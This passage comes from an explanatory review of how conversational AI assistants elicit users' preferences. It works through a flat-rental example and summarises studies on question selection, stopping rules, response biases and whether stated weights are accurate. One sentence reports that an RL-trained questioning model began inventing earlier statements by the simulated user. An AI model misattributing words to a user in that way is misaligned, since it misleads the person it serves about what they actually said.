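| Flat A or Flat C? | 0.125 | 0 | 0.06 bits |
| Flat B or Flat C? | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.02 bits |

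The best question is the one where the two sets of weights predict opposite answers. Both sets rank Flat B above Flat C, so the answer to the last question would give little evidence about which set is right.

Noisier choices make each answer much less informative. With T = 0.5, the user picks Flat A 55% of the time under the first set and 45% under the second, and the expected gain falls to about 0.007 bits. To become 95% sure, the assistant would need three answers in a row favoring the same set when T = 0.1, and 15 when T = 0.5, assuming every question is as informative as this one.

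A system that looks only for unpredictable answers would miss this difference, because the answer to "Flat A or Flat B?" has an entropy of 1 bit at either noise level. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, illustrate the problem with the game 20 Questions, where a player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a famous person. It is hard to predict whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, but it would still be hard if you knew who the person was. In their illustration, that question gains 0.01 bits of information, while "Is this person European?" gains 0.80.

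### What a question is worth

Information is useful to the user only if it could change the recommendation. In the example, choosing Flat A costs the user $150 a month if the second set of weights is right, and choosing Flat B costs $120 a month if the first set is right. If the two sets are equally likely, the expected monthly losses are $75 for Flat A and $60 for Flat B, so if the assistant asks nothing, it should recommend Flat B.

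Suppose the assistant asks "Flat A or Flat B?" and T is 0.1. If the user says Flat A, the assistant recommends it, and the expected loss is about $40. If the user says Flat B, the expected loss is about $32. The average is $36, so the question saves the user about $24 a month, or $280 over a year's lease, which easily justifies the few seconds it takes to answer.

With T = 0.5, the question is worth nothing by itself, because the assistant would recommend Flat B whatever the user answered. An answer of "Flat A" raises the probability of the first set only to 0.55, and Flat B still has the smaller expected loss. The assistant would gain 0.007 bits of information, but its recommendation would not change. Several such questions together could change it, but the assistant shouldn't ask just one.

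This suggests that the assistant should stop when no further question, or short series of questions, would help the user enough to justify the time, the annoyance, and the risk that the user gives up, in which case the assistant can't help at all. To apply this rule, the assistant has to estimate how noisy the user's answers are. Németh and colleagues warn that asking only the minimum number of questions needed to determine the weights makes them very sensitive to each answer, and that some redundancy makes the results more robust. An assistant that underestimates the noise will rely too heavily on each answer and stop too early.

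### GUIDE

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, built a system that combines this kind of Bayesian reasoning with a language model, and tested it on choosing investment portfolios. GUIDE keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability that changes after every answer. It can ask for or use five kinds of input:

- a choice between two portfolios
- a comparison of two criteria, such as whether low risk matters more than low fees
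- a rule, such as a maximum level of risk, which can be strict or flexible
- a statement in the user's own words, which the language model converts into evidence about each criterion
- a reaction to a new criterion that the language model proposes

GUIDE spends at least the first two turns of the conversation finding out which criteria matter to the user. It then compares possible questions of different kinds by how much each should reduce its uncertainty about the portfolio ranking. It also adjusts these estimates, for example by lowering them for kinds of question that have recently yielded little information.

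GUIDE stops once its uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low and stable for several turns. Before recommending anything, it asks a few extra questions chosen to overturn its leading option, and it resumes the normal questions if they succeed. These extra questions make sense because uncertainty about the whole ranking doesn't always reflect uncertainty about the recommendation. For example, an assistant that was sure Flat A was best could recommend it without knowing whether Flat B or Flat C came second.

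Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on a list of 75 portfolios with five simulated investors, such as an aggressive young investor and a conservative retiree. Each investor had hidden weights, and a language model answered GUIDE's questions for the investor. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 15 turns and measured the regret of the portfolio that each system would have recommended after each turn.

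They compared GUIDE with two earlier systems. OPEN, which Handa and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model invent a list of features and then asks the user to choose between pairs of options. PEBOL, which Austin and colleagues introduced the same year, asks yes-or-no questions and updates its estimate of each option's value directly, without weights. The researchers also tested simpler versions of GUIDE that asked only for choices between portfolios. The table gives the average regret, with 0 meaning the best portfolio on the list:

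| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, choices only, no search for criteria | GUIDE, choices only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.237 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.085 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

By turn 5, GUIDE's regret was more than 90% lower than that of either earlier system, OPEN or PEBOL. Some of this advantage may come from the language models, because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. GUIDE's lead over language models that asked their own questions was less clear. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors, and Tiwari and colleagues describe it as competitive for the other three.

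The GUIDE paper attributes the system's strong start to searching for the user's criteria and to prior knowledge about investors from a national survey, but its own comparison supports only the first explanation. Adding the survey data without the search left regret at turn 1 almost unchanged (0.444, against 0.442 with neither), while adding both reduced it to 0.279. This makes sense because GUIDE doesn't use the survey data until it has found the criteria. For someone looking for a flat, the result suggests checking that rent, commute and floor area are the right criteria before asking about their weights.

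After turn 5, full GUIDE's regret rose, doubling by turn 15, while the version that asked only for choices kept its regret below 0.03. The problem was worst for the young investor and the retiree. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late in the conversation, a kind of question that GUIDE hadn't used recently could look informative but disturb an estimate that was already good.

They argue that in real use the stopping rule would end the conversation before this happened. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it, because every simulation ran for all 15 turns so that the systems could be compared. A direct test would record the turn at which GUIDE would have stopped and its regret at that point. Until someone runs one, the safer design for a longer conversation is to mix question types early and then ask only for choices.

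### Better questions, free text and prior knowledge

The other recent systems differ in what they ask and in how much they assume about the user beforehand.

BED-LLM has the language model propose questions, then chooses between them by calculating each one's expected information gain. To do this, the model lists possible answers, such as animals that might be the target in 20 Questions, and the system discards any that contradict earlier replies. With GPT-4o, this raised the success rate at guessing animals from 45% to 93%. When the model saw the same candidate questions but picked one by its own judgment, it succeeded 70% of the time. When the system stopped discarding contradictory possibilities, the rate fell to 25%, so discarding them mattered more than calculating the gain. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may need less of this help.

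Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on users' preferences, which are harder to identify than an animal. It asked 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions each about films, then recommended ten films to each user. Its recommendations were better than those of a model that made up its own questions. Choosing the questions with the least predictable answers brought no such improvement, as you would expect from the thrash metal example.

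Free text can carry much more information than one choice. A user who says "I'd pay a lot to avoid an hour on the train, and I don't need much space" reveals something about two criteria at once. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in *LILO*, using tasks such as designing a car for safety. Their system asks open questions, and a language model uses the replies to judge which of two results the person would prefer. A statistical model then learns from these judgments and proposes new designs to test. Early on, one written message could be more useful than 8 to 16 direct comparisons. The advantage shrank as testing continued, and systems that received exact feedback caught up. LILO also worked better when the language model compared two results than when it scored each one.

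The same language model wrote the simulated user's messages and interpreted them. It may interpret its own messages more accurately than those of a real flat-hunter, for whom "a lot" might mean $100 or $500. An assistant could start with an open question to learn the user's criteria and their rough order of importance, then ask the user to choose between options or give amounts to find out what "a lot" means.

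*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses no questions after the user's first description. In one version, a language model writes a set of weights, looks at the option that ranks first, and revises the weights. In the other, the model runs a tournament, picking the best option from small groups. The researchers compared the results with one person's rankings for each of three tasks, which were choosing flights, headphones and exam timetables.

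The version with weights did significantly better at choosing headphones once the researchers removed firm requirements, such as a strict budget, from the description, while the tournament did well either way. This fits the earlier advice to apply hard limits before using weights. When other people read a single description and tried to pick what the writer wanted, many of their top choices weren't on the writer's own list of favourites, so an assistant should expect to need at least one follow-up question.

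A system can skip some questions by using what it knows about other users. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied how people like an AI's answers to be written, for example how formal or detailed. Their system, CAPE, learns from many people's profiles which preferences tend to go together. After asking a new user five questions, it predicts the preferences it didn't ask about.

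On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE averaged 80.8, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. Asking nothing and assuming every user had average preferences scored about 75.5. CAPE's five questions therefore added only about five points, and choosing them adaptively instead of at random reduced the number needed by about one. Questions could help more when recommending flats, because a wrong guess about the commute can lead to the wrong home instead of a slightly too formal answer. Even so, an assistant with data on past tenants should start from those tenants' preferences and ask about the points where people differ most.

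### What simulated users can't show

LISTEN used rankings from people, but GUIDE, BED-LLM, LILO and CAPE used simulated users to answer the questions in their tests. Simulation lets researchers run thousands of conversations and calculate regret exactly, because they know the user's real preferences. It also removes most of the difficulties described in the earlier sections.

GUIDE's simulated investors have fixed weights, and their scores add up the way GUIDE assumes. They aren't designed to ignore a range, overweight a criterion because the answer is in dollars, or favour the most important criterion when choosing, as real people do. GUIDE's early advantage comes partly from mixing question types, and GUIDE treats all the answers as evidence about the same weights. The simulation can't show whether, with real users, this mixture might cancel out some biases or pull the estimate back and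 forth.

Asking more questions doesn't correct a consistent bias in the user's answers. Suppose a user's real weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the question format makes the user answer as if they were (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). With T = 0.1, after ten questions as informative as "Flat A or Flat B?", the assistant will typically be about 99% sure of the wrong weights. Its uncertainty will be low and stable, so a stopping rule like GUIDE's would end the questioning. Asking in a different format could expose the error, but an assistant that chooses questions by expected information gain has no reason to switch formats unless its likelihood allows for the bias.

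Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues tried a simulated user that elaborated on its answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. The researchers then switched to a simulated user that gave only minimal answers. A real flat-hunter would probably object to an invented statement, but perhaps not to a slightly wrong summary of something they had said.

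Simulated users also don't get tired. In the diabetes trial, 165 people left during a single swing weighting exercise, while every one of GUIDE's simulated investors answered all 15 questions. Researchers could make simulations more realistic by adding behavior that experiments have measured, such as overweighting the criterion being adjusted or leaving after a few hard questions. That would show which systems fail under known biases. Researchers would still need trials with real users to find out whether they are happy living in the flat the system recommended.

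## Holding the exchange in conversation

GUIDE's simulated investors answered all 15 questions, but real shoppers say much less. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) followed 40 people through 80 purchases with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found that they averaged about two turns of dialogue per purchase. Someone choosing a home for a year should have more patience than someone buying a monitor, but an assistant still can't count on more than a few answers.

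This rules out the longest procedures, such as comparing every pair of eight criteria. A ranking, an amount of money or a choice between two flats each fits into one short message. Swing weighting is a borderline case, because typing "100, 60, 40" is easy but the user has to keep an imaginary worst flat in mind. In the diabetes trial, more people dropped out during swing weighting than during choices. The chatbot experiments below don't compare these formats directly, so they can only suggest which ones an assistant should use.

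### What current assistants ask

OpenAI added a tool called shopping research to ChatGPT in late 2025. OpenAI says the tool asks clarifying questions and draws on past conversations before it writes a buyer's guide. Retail TouchPoints' *ChatGPT Dives Deeper into Commerce with New ‘Shopping Research’ Tool* lists questions about budget, who the item is for and which features matter most. Users can then comment on the products the tool finds. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* also lists colour, size and must-have features.

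Asking questions before making a recommendation was not yet the norm when Fortune (2025) described a test of several chatbots. Each had to suggest a gift for someone's mother, and only Rufus first asked about her interests and the price range.

Questions like these would give an assistant a rent limit and a rough order of criteria. But "Which features matter most?" asks for direct weights without giving a range, and in Fischer's experiments direct weighting produced the weights that changed least with the range. None of these descriptions includes asking how much of one feature the user would give up for another, so the assistant would still have to guess the $9 a minute.

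Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started from complete user profiles and removed the answers one by one. They then trained a model to ask for the missing answers, which made it better at narrowing down what the user wants through a sequence of questions.

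### Written instructions or choices

A user can tell an assistant what they want or show it by choosing. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 people in the United States. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only the person's choices, and another only the instructions. The person then chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers checked how often each copy had predicted those choices.

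The agent given the choices matched 74% of the person's new choices, the agent given the instructions matched 71%, and an agent given no information about the person matched 65%. Two informative choices were enough to equal the instructions, but two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better, raised the rate only to 68%. For someone looking for a flat, an easy choice would be between two flats where one is cheaper, closer and larger.

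The main problem seems to have been how people wrote, since text can carry the information. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the 13 choices, an agent given only that description matched 73%. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own averaged 239. An assistant could ask the user to make a few choices, write out what those choices imply, and have the user check the result.

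Ellis and Huang studied choices under risk, where the options differ in amounts of money and probabilities. Their result may not carry over to choosing a flat. Instructions might do better there, because "I'd pay about $90 a month to save ten minutes" is easier to write than a rule for choosing between lotteries. But a longer list of criteria would make complete instructions harder to write.

People also couldn't reliably tell which method worked better for them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both. Among those who did better with one method, 56% picked the better agent when they had to pick one of the two, which is not significantly more than half. So asking users whether they would rather explain or choose may suit their taste, but it won't reliably produce better predictions.

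The two routes can disagree. Ellis and Huang gave a new agent both kinds of information in cases where the two agents had made different predictions. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. If a user writes "I don't mind commuting" and then keeps choosing the closer flat, the recommendation could depend on which company's model the assistant uses, so the assistant should point out the conflict and ask the user about it.

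### When the user has no answer yet

Some questions fail because the user doesn't know enough to answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, people could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference, so these figures don't show that the new preferences were firm.

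The researchers then built a shopping benchmark around this idea. Its simulated shoppers can answer questions about some features immediately, but need to see an example or read an explanation before they form a preference about others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. When it instead had up to five turns of conversation with the shopper, the shopper ended up with the right product only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% in these conversations for any type of product.

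These models, which are older than today's best, asked many questions and showed examples but almost never explained anything. Their examples also tended to repeat features the shopper had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' product descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The benchmark can't prove that explanations help real shoppers, because its simulated shoppers follow rules that make explanations necessary.

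Most people looking for a flat know what $1,700 means to them, but they may find 40 m² hard to picture. Before asking what 30 extra square metres are worth, an assistant could compare both sizes with the user's current home or show a floor plan of each. Otherwise the user may make up a number to be polite, and the additive model will use it like any other answer.

### Asking first or proposing first

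An assistant can also show a flat straight away and learn from the user's reaction. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested this approach on a simplified version of a real problem, choosing new starting times for San Francisco's public schools. Language models played 436 parents, principals and other people with different priorities. An assistant built on GPT-4.1 opened with a standard schedule, and each simulated person responded in ordinary language. The assistant then adjusted the weights or added constraints and proposed another schedule.

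These conversations reached the person's best possible schedule 65% of the time, compared with 17% when the person could send only one message and 26% when that message was supposed to contain everything relevant. People who expressed themselves vaguely also gained a lot from the conversation, reaching their best schedule 57% of the time.

This is good evidence that reactions to proposals contain information that a first request leaves out, at least in simulation. It doesn't show that proposing first beats asking first, because Drossman and colleagues compared long conversations with single exchanges, and the assistant could ask questions during the long ones. The simulated people also had a tool for checking whether a schedule was the best one for them, whereas a flat-hunter who likes Flat A can't look up whether Flat B would suit them better.

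Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 people a series of conversations with a recommendation system and asked them to pick its next message. When the user's wishes were still vague, most picked a question about features, such as the type of film. As the wishes became more specific, more people picked a comparison of particular items, and in the later stages most did. Only 21% thought questions about features were enough in every situation, and only 25% thought comparisons of items were. The researchers collected opinions about how a conversation should go and did not check which questions would have produced the most accurate weights.

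Conversations between people follow a similar course. In *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations*, Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to classify 955 Korean conversations about food and travel. Speakers settled for a good enough option far more often than they searched for the best one. Almost half of their suggestions narrowed the choice to a few options, often two, as in "pizza or pasta?" Speakers rarely ruled out options based on a feature, but when they did, the conversation was unusually likely to end in a decision, possibly because they were already close to deciding.

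Kang and colleagues also found that only 1.9% of responses were open rejections, while 22.5% were indirect ones, such as suggesting something else. People may be blunter with software, but an assistant that proposes a flat should still be ready for a polite refusal. "It looks nice, is there anything closer?" probably means the commute is too long. The user hasn't said how much more rent they would pay for a shorter commute, so the assistant still has to ask.

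For the flats, this suggests first asking for the user's limits and how they rank the criteria, then having them compare real flats. Showing two contrasting flats together also avoids giving either one the advantage of being seen first.

### How the conversation shifts the answer

That head start can be large. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people each make one of six classic choices in a chat. Three of the choices tested for status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what one already has. One of these was between two academic jobs, one with more prestige and the other with a better chance of a permanent contract (the wording is in Pilli and Nallur (2026), *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*). People were more likely to choose a job when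 the chatbot described it as their current position. The same effect appeared in a choice about a public budget, but not in one about investments.

The other three choices tested for framing effects, in which the description of an option changes how many people choose it. In one, people chose between public transport and a car, some after reading about environmental sustainability. Before each choice, half the participants answered simple yes-or-no questions about their tastes, such as whether they liked pop music. The other half answered harder questions that required them to remember details about several musicians and compare them, when the musicians' fees and number of shows depended on one another.

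The demanding questions greatly increased reported mental effort. They also strengthened two of the three framing effects, one about transport and one about a risky decision. The third effect, from describing a restaurant's distance in miles or minutes, was weak after the simple questions and no stronger after the demanding ones. Status quo bias was about the same after both kinds of question.

An assistant is unlikely to ask questions this convoluted, so the results overstate the danger. They still suggest that an assistant should avoid questions that require mental arithmetic, keep earlier figures on the screen, and describe both sides of a tradeoff in the same terms. "Would you pay $360 more to get 40 minutes of your day back?" makes the shorter commute sound more attractive than "$360 more rent, 40 minutes less travel" does. If the user could stay in their current flat, the assistant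 can list it with the other flats under a neutral name, although Pilli and Nallur didn't test whether this reduces the bias.

### What being asked does to the user's judgement

Users who answer questions look less closely at the recommendation that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment in Chicago. Each person worked through three of the decisions with a simulated assistant. In half the cases the assistant answered immediately, and in the other half it first asked two questions about the user's preferences. Each decision had three firm requirements. Of the three recommendations each person saw, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one.

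| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing it | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Asked for a change to suit their preferences | 19% | 11% |

People who answered the questions felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9). They also had less reason to ask for changes, because the recommendation already reflected their preferences, whereas for the other group the assistant had picked between the possible preferences at random. This difference may explain part of the rise in acceptance. Zheng and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

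Acceptance rose by about as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them, so people were about as good at telling faulty recommendations from correct ones. How much harm this does depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If one recommendation in twenty broke a requirement, users would accept a faulty one in about 2.6% of conversations with questions, compared with 2% without them.

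People who had answered questions were more likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the error concerned a topic they had been asked about (60%) than when it lay elsewhere (43%). In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock fitted within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. It then recommended a lock that suited this preference but took two weeks to arrive. Many people apparently didn't go back to check the deadline after answering the question about installation.

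A flat-hunter who has just discussed what a shorter commute is worth may overlook a commute that exceeds their limit. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the topics they asked about and tell users which requirements have been checked. The researchers didn't test either idea, but the first is easy to implement, since ordinary software can compare every flat with every limit just before the assistant recommends one.

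### Reading the weights back

An assistant can also show users what it has inferred and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Their system used a language model to find ten understandable dimensions for each topic, such as emotional depth or humour for films. Each person then made 20 choices between two options. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about the preferences it seemed to reveal, for instance that they loved emotional films. One group could keep or remove each statement. Another could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from wanting to skip them to loving them.

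Even without corrections, the named dimensions predicted unseen choices better than the same number of random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. For the dilemmas, corrections added another 4.5 points when people could keep or remove statements, and 2.3 points when they used the scale. For films, the scale added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing statements made no reliable difference. Corrections helped most when the system had data on only a few choices, which is the usual situation in a chat.

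In every version of the experiment, people preferred the summaries that included their corrections, even in the film version, where the corrections hadn't improved the predictions at all. So a user's "yes, that's me" is weak evidence that the weights are right. The assistant should still read the weights back so the user can object, but it shouldn't count a yes as another measurement.

The statements in this experiment described tastes, but not how much of one thing someone would give up for another. For someone looking for a flat, the assistant should read back how much they would give up for a shorter commute, which is easier to challenge than "You care a lot about your commute". The film results also suggest offering "too low", "about right" and "too high" as answers instead of yes or no.

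### A model conversation for the three flats

The following conversation applies these findings to the user who values a minute at $9. The assistant has already found Flats A, B and C.

1. **Limits and ranges.** The assistant says, "I've found three flats. They cost $1,400 to $2,000 a month, are 20 to 60 minutes from your work and measure 40 to 70 m². Is there a rent, commute or size you couldn't accept? Does anything else matter to you?" The user replies that an hour is the longest commute they could manage, and that nothing else matters much.
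2. **Ranking.** "Imagine a flat with the worst of each: $2,000, 60 minutes and 40 m². Which would you improve first: the rent to $1,400, the commute to 20 minutes or the size to 70 m²? And which second?" The user picks the rent, then the commute.
3. **Threshold question.** "Suppose two flats are the same size, but one is 20 minutes from work and the other 60. What's the most extra rent you'd pay each month for the closer one?" The user says $360.
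4. **Cross-check.** "Now the other way round. If the closer flat cost $300 more, how short would its commute have to be for the two to be equally good?" The user says 27 minutes.
5. **Read-back.** "So ten minutes less travel seems to be worth about $90 a month to you. Is that too low, about right or too high?" The user says it's about right.
6. **Recommendation.** "I'd take Flat A, at $1,400. Its commute is 60 minutes, right at your limit, so please make sure you could do that every day. Flat B costs $600 more. Its shorter commute is worth about $360 to you, and going by your ranking, its extra space is worth $180 at most. I'd want to ask you about space if you'd actually pay more than $400 for the shorter commute, or if Flat B's rent fell below $1,940."

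The assistant leaves any amount out of the third question to avoid anchoring the user's answer, then compares the answer with a threshold the user doesn't see. The earlier threshold of $480 assumed that the assistant knew what the user would pay for space. Here it knows only that the size swing matters less than the commute swing, so the threshold is $400. Flat B offers the whole commute swing and half the size swing, so its advantages are worth at most one and a half times the commute swing. If the commute swing is worth less than $400, those advantages are worth less than the $600 they cost. Flat C is ruled out too, because it costs $300 more than Flat A and has less space, and its three quarters of the commute swing would be worth less than $300.

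The assistant cross-checks by asking for minutes because the dollar answer may be too low. Asking the user to choose between Flats A and B would be a weaker test, because the prominence effect would favour Flat A, the cheaper one. A 27-minute commute saves 33 minutes for $300, or about $9 a minute, which agrees with the first answer. If the user had said 30 minutes, the rate would have been $10 and the shorter commute would have been worth exactly $400. The assistant would then have had to ask what the extra space was worth.

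| Part of the conversation | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming limits before weighting | Untested | The reasoning that a weight can't enforce a limit |
| Naming both ends of each range | Tested with people | Fischer's and Lin's questionnaires |
| Ranking the changes | Tested with people | Swing weighting surveys, including those with patients |
| Asking for an amount of rent | Tested with people | Experiments on tradeoff questions, which also found that people overweight the criterion they answer in |
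| Choosing the question that best separates the options | Tested in simulation | GUIDE and similar systems |
| Asking again in minutes | Untested | The expectation that the two errors go in opposite directions |
| Reading back the exchange rate | Untested | Wojtowicz and colleagues tested statements about tastes with people, but not prices |
| Saying what would change the recommendation | Untested | Suggestions by Zheng and colleagues about showing users what has been checked |

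Most of the tests with people used questionnaires, and nobody has tested the whole sequence in a chat. The sequence is also longer than the two turns Rufus users typically took. If the user seems impatient, the assistant can decide what to drop based on how close the user's answer is to the threshold. A user who would pay only $150 for the shorter commute should take Flat A even if the true value is twice as high, so the assistant can skip the cross-check. At $360, only $40 below the threshold, the cross-check is worth including.

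## How far the resulting weights can be trusted

In the model conversation, the user's answers in dollars and in minutes both came to about $9 a minute. That is reassuring, but the user gave both answers moments apart, before living in any of the flats. It would also help to know whether they choose flats as if a minute were worth $9, whether they would still say $9 next month, and whether they would be happy with Flat A after living in it.

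Weights can pass one of these tests and fail another. A user might say every time that a minute is worth $9 but always choose as if it were worth $15. Another might say $9 and choose accordingly, then discover after a winter of hour-long commutes that they would have paid far more. Most of the research compares what people say with what they choose.

### Whether stated weights match people's choices

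Psychologists have long doubted that people know what drives their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people who explain a judgment usually name a plausible cause rather than observe their own thinking, so they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

Nisbett and Wilson relied on a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein for their evidence on weights. In most of the studies it covered, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients or stockbrokers assessed shares. Researchers inferred from these judgments how much weight each expert had given to each piece of information, then compared the inferred weights with those the experts reported. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that all the studies had found "serious discrepancies" between the two.

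Nisbett and Wilson noticed that almost all of the studies had also found some agreement between the weights experts reported and the weights their judgments implied. They suspected that the experts were only repeating rules from their training. To check, they proposed asking people for their weights before those people made any judgments, or asking what weights the average stockbroker uses. If those answers predicted the judgments as well as the reports experts gave afterward, the reports would be no evidence that the experts had insight into their own thinking.

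This objection matters less to an assistant than to a psychologist. If a user settled on $9 a minute years ago and actually chooses that way, the assistant can use the figure whether it comes from introspection or memory.

John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, got around the problem by teaching people a new set of weights. Each of 17 students saw 100 imaginary diamonds with scores from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carat. The student guessed each diamond's price, and a computer then showed the true one. In the first experiment, each extra point raised the price by 400 for carat, 200 for cut, 100 for clarity and 50 for colour, with some random variation in the price. The students never saw this formula. Afterwards, they ranked the four criteria and weighted them using Edwards's SMART method.

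John and Edwards scored the diamonds with each student's weights and with the true weights, then correlated the two sets of scores. For the nine students in the first experiment, the median correlation was 0.94 for both the rankings and the SMART weights. Equal weights would have given 0.76, and looking only at carat would have given 0.86. Three students did noticeably worse. They ranked cut first, even though their own price guesses reflected nearly the right weights. They may have been repeating a common belief about real diamonds, which is the kind of mistake Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

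In the second experiment, four students learned prices for diamonds whose colour and clarity rose together, and their weights again matched the true ones closely. The other four had the version most like a shortlist of flats, in which colour was high when clarity was low, and cut was high when carat was low. Two of these four never learned to price the diamonds well, so John and Edwards called the results for this version inconclusive.

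A correlation of 0.94 between scores also does not guarantee the right recommendation. Suppose the flat-hunter's true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but they report 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Across a large set of flats whose criteria vary independently and by similar amounts, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.97. Yet the reported weights would wrongly put Flat B ahead of Flat A.

Other evidence gives less reason to trust stated weights. *Ingredients of intuitive regression* describes an experiment in which people learned to predict events from numerical cues. The weights inferred from their predictions were more accurate than the weights they stated, so people can learn to use weights without being able to report them equally well.

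### Reports after a hundred choices

The strongest evidence that people know their own weights comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen. Each person in the first group made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed on nine criteria. They then reported how much they had cared about each one. The researchers fitted weights to the choices and compared them with each person's report:

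| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single criterion | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Using only each person's three heaviest criteria | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Share of people who used a single criterion | About half | About half | 15% |
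| Average error in a weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

About half of the people choosing homes used only one criterion, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The match was still good when these people were excluded (second row). The match was weaker for films, even though the films were real and people had to watch a trailer for one they had chosen.

The people in the second group saw all of another person's choices and earned more money for accurate reports. Even so, their reports correlated less with the inferred weights than the choosers' own reports did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the choosers knew something that their choices alone didn't reveal. The result of the home experiment surprised decision scientists. When Morris and colleagues described the experiment to 147 of them, their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44,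 and only three predicted 0.80.

Even a perfect correlation of this kind doesn't guarantee that the system will recommend the right flat, because the correlation is unaffected if a person makes all their weights too equal. That mistake can be enough to put Flat B ahead of Flat A. The average error is more informative. If the rent swing is set at 1, the flat-hunter's commute swing is worth 0.6 and the area swing 0.4. Raising both by 0.13 would make Flat B's advantages worth about $597 a month, just under the $600 they cost, so Flat A would still win. The errors for the criteria that matter could be larger than the average, because the average includes criteria that people correctly said they had ignored.

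Accuracy varied widely between people, from almost perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues couldn't find out why. People with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate, and neither were people who described themselves as insightful. An assistant therefore can't identify unreliable users by asking how well they know themselves.

People also don't always combine the criteria as the additive model does. Only 40% of participants seemed to weigh the size of each difference. Others used shortcuts, such as noting which home was better on each criterion but not by how much. Someone choosing a flat this way would treat a saving of two minutes the same as a saving of forty. When asked which shortcuts they had used, between 35% and 47% of people got all of them right.

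People may also claim to consider more factors than they do. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of human feedback to AI systems, found that participants whose decisions depended on very few features still tended to report others as relevant. A user who lists eight criteria may be choosing by only two or three.

### Reports after fourteen choices

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, worried that a hundred or more choices would tire people and push them towards using a single criterion, so their first study had 239 people make only 14 choices each. Each choice was between three imaginary houses that differed on six criteria, including commute, size and mortgage. People then divided 100% among the criteria according to how much each had influenced them, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 9.

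The correlation between stated and inferred weights was 0.54 for the percentages and 0.50 for the ratings. In a second study with 825 people, the correlations for the percentages ranged from 0.48 to 0.51 across choices of houses, jobs, colleges and romantic partners.

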